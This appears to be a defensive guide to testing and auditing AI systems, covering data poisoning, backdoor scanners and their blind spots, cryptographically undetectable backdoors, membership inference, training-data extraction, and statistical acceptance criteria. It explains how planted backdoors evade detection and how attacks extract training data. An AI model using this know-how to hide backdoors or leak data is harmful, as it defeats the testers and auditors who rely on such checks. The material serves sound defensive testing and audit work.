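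*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. This assumption may not hold if the trigger is a sticker that hides the pistol, because classifiers trained on clean data could then vote "toy" as well.

To withstand 200 poisoned photos, the photo service would need a lead of more than 400 votes, and so at least 401 classifiers. Each would learn from only about 2,500 of the million images, and the service would have to run every photo through all of them. Classifiers trained on so few images are weak and disagree with one another, which reduces the lead. The guarantee also depends heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a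 set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on the colour photos of CIFAR-10.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each image to train several classifiers according to a fixed scheme. Further improvements may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting over separate groups already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the classifier learns from as few examples as possible.

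An assessor who receives such a certificate should ask whether all 401 classifiers started from the same downloaded model. If they did, a backdoor in that model could change every vote at once, and the guarantee would not apply.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

Backdoor scanners examine a finished model or its training data. Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give a particular label to almost any image, and repeats the search for every label. If a patch of 40 pixels is enough for "toy" while every other label needs hundreds, the model probably has a backdoor for "toy". This method, called trigger inversion, requires white-box access. Other scanners compare the network's internal activity on training images that share a label and flag the images it processes differently. A sticker photo labelled "toy" may stand out because the network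 relied on the sticker rather than the shape of the toy.

These methods fail in known ways. A search for small patches will miss a trigger spread over the whole image, such as a faint tint. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a trigger in text can be a sentence structure or a writing style, so there may be no single word to find. An attacker can also add correctly labelled photos of furniture with the same sticker, so that the trigger works only on weapons. A search for a patch that works on every image may then find nothing. Berghoff and colleagues write that comparing internal activity works only in some cases, and that a person may have to decide which odd images are malicious.

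False alarms are a problem too. If most toys in the training data carry one manufacturer's logo, the logo may act as a trigger even though nobody planted it.

The tester knows which models from the insertion test contain a backdoor, so can use them to check a scanner before relying on it. A scanner that finds the backdoor in the model with 1,000 poisoned photos but not in the one with 100 is too weak for the photo service's threat model. If a scanner also flags the clean models, people will soon ignore its warnings. ETSI lists trigger detection and backdoor detection among its countermeasures, so a provider could nominally meet that item with either of these flawed scanners.

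### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Their most general theorem concerns black-box testers, who can only send queries to a model. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, then a trainer can add a backdoor to any trained model, and these testers cannot distinguish the result from the original. The construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key verifies them. The trainer adds a step that treats part of each input as a message and the rest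 as its signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Anyone with the secret key can adjust any input slightly to give it a valid signature. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the two models differ. A tester who inspects the model itself might still notice the extra step, since the construction does not hide it.

A stronger theorem covers white-box testers who see all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer of a small network with random numbers and trains only the output layer. The malicious trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm but draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret direction. Telling this distribution from the correct one is as hard as finding nearly shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. So if worst-case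 lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, including methods that look for statistical outliers in the network's activity. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple network, based on the planted-clique problem of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden among randomly connected ones.

### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

Researchers and AI systems overturned several long-held beliefs about computation in 2026, so it is worth checking each assumption.

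The exponential time hypothesis, under which solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, was refuted in October. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation from November. Goldwasser and colleagues did not assume the hypothesis. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would rule out one-way functions, but the new algorithms are slower than that, so one-way functions may still exist.

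Individual signature schemes can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens one called HAWK. The black-box theorem still holds, because an attacker can build a signature scheme from any one-way function and would use a scheme other than HAWK.

The lattice assumption came closer to failing in November, when an AI model at Anthropic found a much faster quantum attack on some problems about module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. The white-box theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and some of its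 other findings strengthen the theory behind those systems. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026), which presents another quantum algorithm, concludes that the algorithm does not affect learning with errors, the standard problem behind unstructured-lattice cryptography, because it needs more samples than an attacker can get.

*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that, as of September, nobody knew an efficient method for finding hidden cliques much smaller than √*n* in a network of *n* points. No published research has therefore refuted any of the three assumptions, though none has been proved.

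### What the theorems mean for a tester

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their white-box theorem only for simple networks with one hidden layer. They leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights would survive the ordinary training of a deep network. An attacker activates the white-box backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who obtains one altered input and its original can work out the pattern and use it too.

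More importantly, these theorems assume that the attacker trains the model. The weapons sellers only upload photos, and Kaneko shows that people in their position cannot plant a backdoor with this kind of cryptographic protection. If poisoned examples can teach a model the rule "sticker means toy", a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails because the model cannot learn it either. In experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and was too hard for the defender to learn.

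The proof assumes that the attacker influences training only through labels and does not tailor the poisoned images to the secret rule. It also assumes the defender has inputs already sorted into those that set off the backdoor and those that don't, which a provider that has not yet discovered the attack would lack. After an incident, however, staff should keep every photo that fooled the model, since these could be enough to reconstruct the trigger.

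Undetectable backdoors are therefore mainly a concern for customers who let someone else train their model and for providers who download one. A scan that finds no backdoor does not prove that such a model is safe. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers the customer supplied. This takes a lot of computation, and it does not help if the customer relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm. Adding noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, neutralises backdoors that need only a small change to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

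### Testing a downloaded model

Like the photo service, many developers start from a pre-trained model because training from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, as Berghoff and colleagues note. Checking the model file's hash will not reveal a backdoor that was in the model when the publisher released it.

Providers can test whether their own training overwrites anything harmful in a downloaded model, as they often assume it will. They can plant a backdoor in a copy of the model, run the normal weekly training on clean data, and measure the attack success rate before and after. If the rate falls from 98% to 90%, training offers little protection. A fall to 2% is encouraging, but only for that backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard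 training method. A provider could notice that its training had no effect, but a real attacker might make only the backdoor resistant to training.

Starting from random weights removes the risk from the downloaded file but usually lowers accuracy or lengthens training. A provider that does use a downloaded file can train a second model from another publisher's file and compare the two models' labels on live traffic. The comparison would flag a photo of a weapon with a sticker on it if one model labeled it "toy" and the other "weapon". This works even against a backdoor that no scanner could find, because the attacker must eventually use the trigger, but it fails if both files contain the same backdoor. It also doubles the computing needed to label each photo.

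### The cost of retraining

Testing four poison levels with three repeats each takes twelve retrainings. If each weekly training run costs $5,000, a complete test of one trigger costs $60,000. For a large language model, repeating the whole training even once may be unaffordable.

Some shortcuts reduce the cost:

- Send marked images through the filters without retraining. This is cheap enough to do every week and shows whether the poison would get in, though not what it would do.
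- Continue from a saved, partly trained model, as Souly and colleagues did in their German-switching experiment. It gave the same main result as their full training runs.
- Use a smaller model. Their results support this for simple backdoors in language models, because the number of documents needed hardly changed between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.
- Plant several backdoors with different stickers in one run. They may interfere with one another, and the larger total makes an alarm more likely, so the filter results from such a run will look too good.

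The tester should state which shortcuts the test used, since each leaves something out. Better methods may follow. Germany's agency for cybersecurity innovation, Cyberagentur, announced in *AI training under fire* (January 2026) that three groups had begun work on protecting the training process against manipulation, as part of a five-year, €25 million programme.

A provider that retrains every week cannot repeat the full test each time. The photo service could run the filter test before each retraining and the full test once a year. It should also repeat the full test whenever it adds a data source, changes a filter or switches to a new starting model.

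## Testing whether a model reveals its training data

A trained model may reveal its training data even if the provider encrypts the data, restricts who may read it and checks every hash. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit the records, and anyone who can query the model sees the effect in its outputs. For example, the person investigating a seller has a copy of a photo and wants to know whether the invented photo service trained on it. A trial account is enough to find out, regardless of the access controls on the stored images.

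### How to run a membership-inference test

The simplest attack relies on the loss. Training lowers it on the training records, so the attacker guesses that any record with a low loss was one of them. But a clear photo of a chair has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this problem in their likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which estimates how models treat the same record with and without training on it. A provider can run it like this:

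1. Take a pool of comparable records, such as 20,000 user photos from the same month. Choose half at random for training and hold the others back.
2. Train reference models in the same way as the real one, each on a different random half of the pool, so that half of them have seen any given photo.
3. For each photo, note the probability *p* that each reference model gives the correct label, and convert it to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The converted values roughly follow a normal distribution. Fit one distribution to the models that trained on the photo and another to those that did not.
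4. Query the real model and convert its probability too. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at that value divided by the height of the second.
5. Set a threshold that very few of the held-back photos exceed, for example 0.1%. This is the false-positive rate. Report the share of training photos that exceed the same threshold, which is the true-positive rate.

Suppose the converted values for one photo average 4 in the models trained on it and 2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the real model gives a value of 4.5 (a probability of 98.9%), the ratio is e³, or about 20, which is evidence that the photo was in the training data. For an easy photo, both groups might average 4.5, and the same 98.9% would give a ratio of 1, which is not evidence either way.

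Training reference models is the main cost. Carlini and colleagues used 256 of them for most datasets, which was practical because a small image classifier took six minutes to train. If one training run of the photo service's model costs $5,000, even 64 reference models would cost $320,000.

### Why average accuracy hides the exposed records

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first seriously harms anyone.

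Actual attacks show the same problem. Against a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the simple loss attack was right 59.4% of the time but identified none of the training photos at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It was good at recognising photos that were not in the training data. Another attack was right only 53.5% of the time but identified 2.2% of the training photos at the same false-positive rate, because it concentrated on outliers. LiRA identified 8.4%, with an accuracy of 63.8%.

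The true-positive rate can also mislead if testers calculate it over a whole dataset. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) measured the rate for each image separately, using 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate was about 4% overall but 99.9% for the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous, or unusual, such as a boat on land. Adding thousands of ordinary images would lower the overall rate without protecting any of these.

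Training 20,000 models is impractical for a routine test, so Aerni and colleagues used 64 models and planted canaries, which are marker records designed to be as exposed as the most exposed real ones. Their canaries were 500 images with random wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising. They put each canary in the training data of half the models. The result came close to that for the most exposed image. Testing the 500 most exposed real images instead gave only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

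They then tested five defences using canaries and attacks adapted to each defence, and found about ten times as much leakage as with a standard test over the whole dataset. One defence replaced the model's confidence scores with random ones in the same order. Hiding scores this way can stop a standard attack, but other attacks need only the label.

### From an attack result to a privacy loss

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* and *D*′ two training sets that differ by one record, and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

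P[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · P[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + *δ*

Here *δ* is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, often around one in 100,000. Now let *D* contain the record under test and let *S* be all the models for which the attack returns "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. Rearranging gives

*ε* ≥ ln((true-positive rate − *δ*) / false-positive rate)

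Suppose an attack finds 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ignoring *δ* and sampling error, the privacy loss *ε* is at least ln(0.05/0.001), or about 3.9. A provider that had promised *ε* = 2 would have made a mistake in its proof or its code.

Sampling error matters because the false-positive rate is estimated from so few false alarms. With 10,000 held-back records, a rate of 0.1% means ten false alarms. Allowing for chance in both rates, and treating the records as independent, the tester could claim with 95% confidence only that *ε* is at least about 3.2. With 1,000 held-back records, there would be only one false alarm, and the lower bound on *ε* would be nearly useless.

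The inequality also shows how much protection a promised *ε* gives. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, *ε* = 1 keeps the true-positive rate below about 0.3%, while at *ε* = 8 the definition allows a true-positive rate of up to 99.97%.

The usual way to train with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits how far each record can move the parameters in one step and then adds random noise. Strong guarantees reduce accuracy. Aerni and colleagues report that very high accuracy on CIFAR-10 can require an *ε* above 100 million, which guarantees nothing. Even so, DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy leaked less in their tests than any of the five other defences. A huge *ε* therefore does not prove that a model leaks badly, and the provider needs an attack test to find out.

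### Auditing from a single training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that doesn't require training reference models. The auditor prepares a set of canaries, for example 1,000, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor ranks the canaries by how well the model fits them, guesses that the highest-ranked were included and the lowest-ranked were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

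If *δ* is zero, each guess has at most an e^*ε*/(e^*ε* + 1) chance of being right, which is 73% for *ε* = 1. Suppose 95 of 100 guesses are right. If 95% were the true probability, *ε* would be at least ln(95/5), or about 2.9. After allowing for luck, the auditor can be 95% confident that *ε* is at least 2.2. For the photo service, the audit could use an ordinary weekly training run, so it would add little to the cost of training.

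The method often finds only part of the privacy loss. Steinke and colleagues used parameters from throughout training to audit a model with a proven limit of *ε* = 4, and showed a loss of at least 1.8. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports lower bounds close to zero for models trained with *ε* = 1, whichever canaries the auditors used, and large differences between runs.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) prove in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that even the best one-run audit will miss some leaks. This can happen when the training procedure exposes only a few records, exposes records only rarely, or mixes them so thoroughly that nobody can isolate the effect of one without knowing the others. In their starkest example, an algorithm publishes one training record at random. The person whose record is published has no privacy, but an auditor who has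 to guess whether each of many canaries was in the training data does barely better than chance. A one-run audit can therefore provide good evidence of a leak but only weak evidence of privacy.

Outside assessors usually cannot add anything to the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit they can run after the model's release, which compares records known to be in the training data (members) with records known not to be (non-members). The two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, vocabulary alone is enough to tell many of them apart. The auditor therefore estimates how well the records' features predict membership and corrects the result for that. This works only if the features of the two groups overlap enough.

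### Extraction tests for generative models

The photo service returns only labels, so it cannot reproduce a training record. The mail assistant could, if its provider had trained the model on customers' emails. The basic test is to give the model the opening of a training record and compare its continuation with the rest of the record.

The test result depends on what counts as a match. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on emails from the energy company Enron, with canaries mixed in. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary and compared its next ten tokens with the canary's by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A distance of zero means a verbatim copy. Allowing a distance of one or two also catches an address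 with a small mistake, but it counts some lucky guesses as matches, since many emails contain the same phrases.

Mitchell and colleagues corrected for lucky completions by running the same test on 3,000 canaries held back from training. If a model completes 90 planted canaries and 20 held-back ones within the chosen distance, the result is 70, and reporting only the 90 would overstate the leak.

The canaries came from an instruction-following version of the same pre-trained model, set to a high "temperature", which makes the choice of words more random. They were odd enough for the fine-tuned model to memorise but still resembled emails. They contained no customer's data, so staff could read them freely and plant each one several times. Moderate temperatures worked best for extraction and higher ones for membership inference, so a provider that runs both tests may need two sets of canaries.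 The canaries also left detectable traces in 100,000 synthetic emails that the fine-tuned model wrote, so a provider that releases only synthetic data can still test it for leaks.

The number of attempts also matters. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), most evaluations make a single query or always take the most likely next token. Real users can ask again and get a different answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of reproducing a record, a single query will almost always miss it, but 230 attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one copy.

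Safeguards in commercial products do not always prevent extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests with fourteen books on four commercial models, two of which produced text from the books without a jailbreak. Extraction tests also find only part of what a model has memorised, so a failed attempt does not show that the text is absent.

### Whether membership inference works on large language models

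Several research groups had reported success against large language models, with AUCs of around 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. Many of these tests used older web pages as members and pages from after the model's training cutoff as non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that a classifier could separate such sets without querying the model, for instance by working out whether a text dated from before or after 2023. Small differences in how researchers collected the two sets can also make it possible to tell them apart without the model, as can unusual records that stand out even when the sets match on average.

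An assessor can easily check whether differences between training records and other records could inflate a membership inference attack's score by asking for the result of a blind classifier, which tries to tell the two apart without access to the model. If the classifier beats chance, the attack's score may have nothing to do with the model.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an outsider would have to retrain the model without a particular record to know the false-positive rate for that record. This is impossible for a commercial model. A provider that randomly chose which records to include before training does not have this problem.

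Outsiders can introduce their own randomness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher add a random nine-digit number to each article and later compare the model's loss on that number with its loss on other nine-digit numbers. If the model never saw the article, the true number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being among the 1,000 with the lowest loss, out of a billion possibilities. A customer could use the same method to check a provider's promise not to train on the customer's files, provided the service reveals token probabilities.

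Two experiments with random assignment give more reliable evidence. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and attacked them with LiRA. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and larger models were not consistently more exposed. Repeated passes through the data made the attack much more effective. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Results for models that saw each record once are therefore weak evidence of safety for a provider that fine-tunes for many passes on a small set of customer records.

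In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last pre-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. Their reference model was the institute's released version, which had trained on the same data apart from the replaced passages and was a better reference than any real attacker would have. Even so, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the basic test identified only 3.8% of the documents that appeared once in the model's training data. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 16.5%. Without any reference model, the attacks performed close to chance.

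Collections of documents were much easier to detect. With thirteen matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on a collection. Repeated documents were also easier to detect, and the test caught most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. A customer's mailbox contains far more than thirteen emails, many of them quoted again in replies, so the mailbox as a whole may be exposed even if the test rarely detects single documents.

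Both experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, and their main figures are averages, which have the weakness that Aerni and colleagues identified. A provider also cannot substitute a membership test for an extraction test. Hayes and colleagues checked the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were in it. A 90% chance of extracting the easiest of those would have required about 230,000 attempts.

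### Model inversion and model theft

Carlini and colleagues distinguish extraction, which recovers individual records, from model inversion, which recovers the general features of a class. The harm from inversion depends on what the classes are. Reconstructing a typical "toy" from the photo service would harm nobody, but in a face-recognition system each class is one person, so a typical member of the class is that person's face. To test for this, a tester can start from random noise, change the image step by step to raise the score for one person, and then ask people to pick that person out of a line-up. The line-up should include similar faces, and the tester should repeat the test with people who were never in the training data, because a vague face will match someone by chance.

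Model theft, or model extraction, copies the model instead of the data, often as a first step towards other attacks. To test for it, the tester sends the model a fixed number of queries, trains a substitute on the answers and measures how often the two models agree on new inputs. The test also needs a baseline, which is the agreement an attacker could reach without any queries. For example, the public starting model, fine-tuned on the attacker's own labels, might agree with the photo service on 89% of photos. If the substitute agrees on 91%, the queries raised agreement by two percentage points.

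### What the criteria leave to the tester

The AI Act and the voluntary criteria mostly name confidentiality attacks without specifying a metric, and the Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps mention *ε* but set no maximum for it. A provider could therefore run the simple loss attack, find no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and present this as a confidentiality test, even though the LiRA attack identified 8.4% of members at that rate on the same kind of model.

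The best reason to leave the metric open is that which records are most exposed, and which attack finds them, depends on the system. Mislabelled images are excellent canaries for an ordinary classifier but useless for testing a system that ignores labels for most of its training. A standard that prescribed them would give such a system a misleadingly good result, and providers would have an incentive to design defences for the prescribed test. Metrics also go out of date. BSI published AIC4 in February 2021, ten months before Carlini and colleagues argued against using average accuracy, so a metric fixed at that time could easily have been the wrong one.

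This is a good argument for letting testers choose the attack and the canaries, but less so for letting them choose what to report. A criterion could require testers to report the true-positive rate at a stated low false-positive rate, measured on the records they expect to be most exposed. It could also require the number of held-back records and the reasons for choosing those canaries. These requirements would suit an image classifier and a language model equally well, and would make it easy to spot a test that used only the loss attack.

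## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Every test described so far produces a number, such as robust accuracy, attack success rate or true-positive rate. The provider has to decide whether that number is good enough to release the model. An auditor may later have to judge whether the provider had good grounds for that decision.

### Writing an acceptance criterion

The provider should write down the result a model must reach before anyone runs the test, because a limit chosen afterwards is usually one that the model already meets. "The model is robust against adversarial images" is useless as a criterion, since no test result would contradict it. For the invented photo service, a usable criterion could look like this:

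| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System version | The model trained in week 48, behind the live upload page |
| Attack | Crops, blur and rotation that get a weapon photo labelled anything but "weapon", chosen by a tester who knows the defences |
| Attacker's budget | A trial account and 1,000 queries per photo |
| Metric | Of the weapon photos labelled correctly before the attack, the share for which at least one altered version gets through |
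| Threshold | Below 5% |
| Confidence | 95%, based on 300 such photos picked at random from last month's uploads |

The choice of metric matters most. If a seller needs 400 queries to get one photo of a pistol past the model, the success rate per query is only 0.25%, even though the pistol is now listed for sale. Calculating the rate per photo avoids understating the attack's success.

The 5% limit also needs a justification. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe the audit catalogue of the testing company TÜV Austria in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*. They derive such limits from the business case and the provider's legal duties, then refine them through a risk analysis. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) requires anyone who follows it to justify each pass mark by the system's intended use and the setting it runs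 in.

For the photo service, the reasoning might be that about 40 sellers a month will try, so a 5% success rate means two illegal listings a month, which the marketplaces' own moderators can probably catch. A manager can disagree with any step of that reasoning, which they couldn't do if they were told only that "5% is our standard".

### No success in 300 attempts

Suppose testers attack 300 photos and every attack fails. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate the chance would be even smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

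In general, the upper bound *p* after *n* failed attempts is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which is close to 3/*n*. Bounding the rate at 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts.

One success in 300 gives an upper bound of about 1.6%. Eight give about 4.8% and nine about 5.2%, so the photo service passes with eight successes and fails with nine. Nine out of 300 is only 3%, but 300 photos are too few to rule out a true rate of 5%. The provider can plan a larger test, but it should not keep adding photos until the bound drops below 5%, because each repeated check is another chance to pass by luck.

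The calculation is also valid only if the attempts are independent. If a tester of the hypothetical mail assistant makes ten attempts on each of 30 emails, the test has 300 attempts but only 30 separate cases. If all the attempts fail, the tester can conclude that attacks would succeed within ten attempts on at most about 9.5% of such emails, a much weaker bound than 1%.

The bound covers only the attacks tried. On GPT-5 Mini, for example, a standard injection template always failed, but an adaptive search usually succeeded. A tester could have run the template 300 times and correctly calculated a success rate "below 1%, with 95% confidence". More attempts with the same template would have made that figure more precise but no less misleading. Only certified robustness avoids this limit.

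### Showing that a model meets a minimum

Some criteria set a minimum instead of a maximum, for example that the model must label at least 90% of photos correctly. Schweighofer and colleagues test whether a model meets such a minimum by assuming that it does not and calculating how likely the test result would then be. If the probability is below 5%, they reject the assumption and the model passes.

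In one example, the required accuracy is 90% and the measured accuracy is 94%. If that measurement comes from 94 correct answers out of 100, the tested model fails, because a model whose true accuracy was only 90% would do at least this well 11.7% of the time. With 188 correct out of 200, that probability drops to 3.2% and the tested model passes.

A good model is therefore more likely to fail a small test than a large one. A model with a true accuracy of 94% would pass the 100-photo test only about 28% of the time, because it needs at least 96 correct answers. With 500 photos, it would pass more than 90% of the time.

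A provider can make the test much easier to pass by reversing the assumption, presuming that the model is good enough and failing it only if the result is significantly worse than 90%. A model that gets 86 of 100 photos right would then pass, since a model with a true accuracy of 90% does that badly or worse about 12% of the time. The fewer photos the provider uses, the easier it is to pass. The phrase "not significantly below the minimum" in a test report is a sign of this mistake.

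Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false pass. If a model is exactly at the minimum, each test may give it up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. A team that adjusts and retests such a model ten times has up to a 40% chance of at least one false pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests could allow at most a 0.5% chance of a false pass. The team has to know the number of tests in advance, and the stricter threshold makes good models fail more often.

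For services that retrain regularly, Schweighofer and colleagues propose testing versions in the order they appear. Each version is tested at the full 5% significance level if every earlier version has passed. The sequence ends after one failure, which is a problem for a service that still has 51 versions to test that year. A variant, the fallback procedure, divides the 5% among the versions beforehand so that testing can continue after a failure.

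### After a failed test

If 40 of the 300 weapon photos get through (13.3%), the provider can add a countermeasure, restrict how customers use the service, or accept the risk.

Adversarial training is the obvious countermeasure, but it lowers accuracy. If the photo service handled 100,000 photos a week and lost the 8.5 percentage points that Bunzel measured on average for ImageNet models, it would return 8,500 more wrong labels a week. If ten sellers a week tried to get a weapon through, cutting their success rate from 13% to 4% would stop about one illegal listing a week. Few marketplaces would accept that trade-off, even though most of the wrong labels would be harmless, such as a chair labelled "toy", and the weapon might do harm.

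Human review may take less work here. The service could send a photo to a person whenever the model ranks another label highest but still gives "weapon" a probability above 1%. Reviewing 500 such photos a week, at ten seconds each, would take under an hour and a half. The testers would then have to attack the new arrangement, because a seller who knows about it will try to push the probability below 1%.

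A restriction might forbid marketplaces from using the label as their only check for weapons, or bar strangers from trial accounts. The provider needs some way to tell whether customers comply, because stating the first restriction in the user manual has no effect if no marketplace has moderators to check listings.

The remaining option is to accept the risk. ETSI requires each system to have a named owner with authority to spend money on reducing risks or to accept them. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) recommends rules that settle in advance who investigates a problem, who chooses the remedy and who approves continued use. It also recommends that someone track each problem until the provider has solved it or formally accepted it.

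For the photo service, the entry should give the measured rate of 13.3%, the expected number of illegal listings, the reason for accepting them, a name and an expiry date. Without the date, a decision made for one version tends to cover every later one.

A weakness of TS 104 008 is that a risk is no longer assessed once the provider accepts it. A service could fail its evasion test, have a manager accept the result and then show the status "conformant", with nobody measuring evasion any more. Providers should keep measuring accepted risks, since an evasion rate of 13% may rise to 40% after the next retraining.

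### What the auditor examines

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish a robustness test from an audit. A test shows how a system behaved under certain conditions. An auditor judges whether the evidence as a whole supports a specific claim about the system, and so starts with the claim and works back to the records.

For the photo service, the auditor would compare the date of the acceptance criterion with the date of the test, and the hash of the tested model with the hash of the model customers use. Recounting the successes from the raw logs and rerunning a sample of the attacks both take little time. The auditor would also look for tests that the provider ran but left out of its report, because a single pass is weaker evidence if it followed nine failures.

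Schweighofer and colleagues report that TÜV Austria's auditors have found test sets that were too small, statistical tests based on wrong assumptions, and providers that had not considered attacks by their own users. Some providers had never tested their input filters separately from the rest of the system.

The auditor's independence also affects how far the evidence can be trusted. Owotogbe and colleagues want the audit report to disclose who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor helped to build or run the system. A firm that sold the provider its attack detector has a conflict of interest when judging whether the detector works.

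### How much access an audit needs

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued the point in a 2024 paper whose title is its conclusion, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Owotogbe and colleagues draw on it to distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access is enough to confirm that an attack works, and to repeat the provider's query-only tests.
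- With white-box access, the auditor can also run gradient attacks and check whether a defence merely hides the gradients.
- Outside-the-box access covers the code, documents, training data and internal test results. The auditor needs it to assess poisoning controls, or to find out how many tests the provider ran before one succeeded.

Access to a model's parameters and access to internal records provide different evidence. An auditor who has only the parameters can attack the photo service's model thoroughly without learning who can change its training data.

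Providers have legitimate reasons to limit access, such as protecting trade secrets and the privacy of people in the training data. Owotogbe and colleagues accept this, but they want a written policy on what the auditor may inspect, for how long, and how the restrictions limit what the auditor can conclude. If the provider cannot hand over the parameters, the auditor could choose the attack and watch the provider's staff run it on the provider's machines.

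That does not help if the provider lacks access itself. The company behind the mail assistant may rent its language model from another firm and be unable to show anyone the parameters. Two respondents to Owotogbe and colleagues' survey independently pointed out this gap, and the team added a requirement on outside components. The auditor should identify these components, consider what would happen if one failed or changed, and narrow the conclusion where inspection is impossible. For the mail assistant, the auditor might cover the tool permissions and filters fully, but the model only as tested through its interface in November.

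### How a weak model can meet a process criterion

Suppose a criterion requires a provider to test its model against adversarial attacks, document the results and decide how to deal with them. The provider hires good testers, whose attacks succeed on 60% of photos. It documents this result, and a director signs a statement accepting the risk. The auditor finds that the test was competent, the record is complete and someone with authority made the decision, so the provider meets the criterion. A Type 2 attestation would show that it met the criterion all year.

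Nobody has cheated here, because the criterion requires the provider to take certain steps and the provider took them. AIC4 largely works this way, and BSI itself leaves open how far anyone can audit robustness. A customer will find the 60% figure in the disclosed limits but not in the auditor's opinion.

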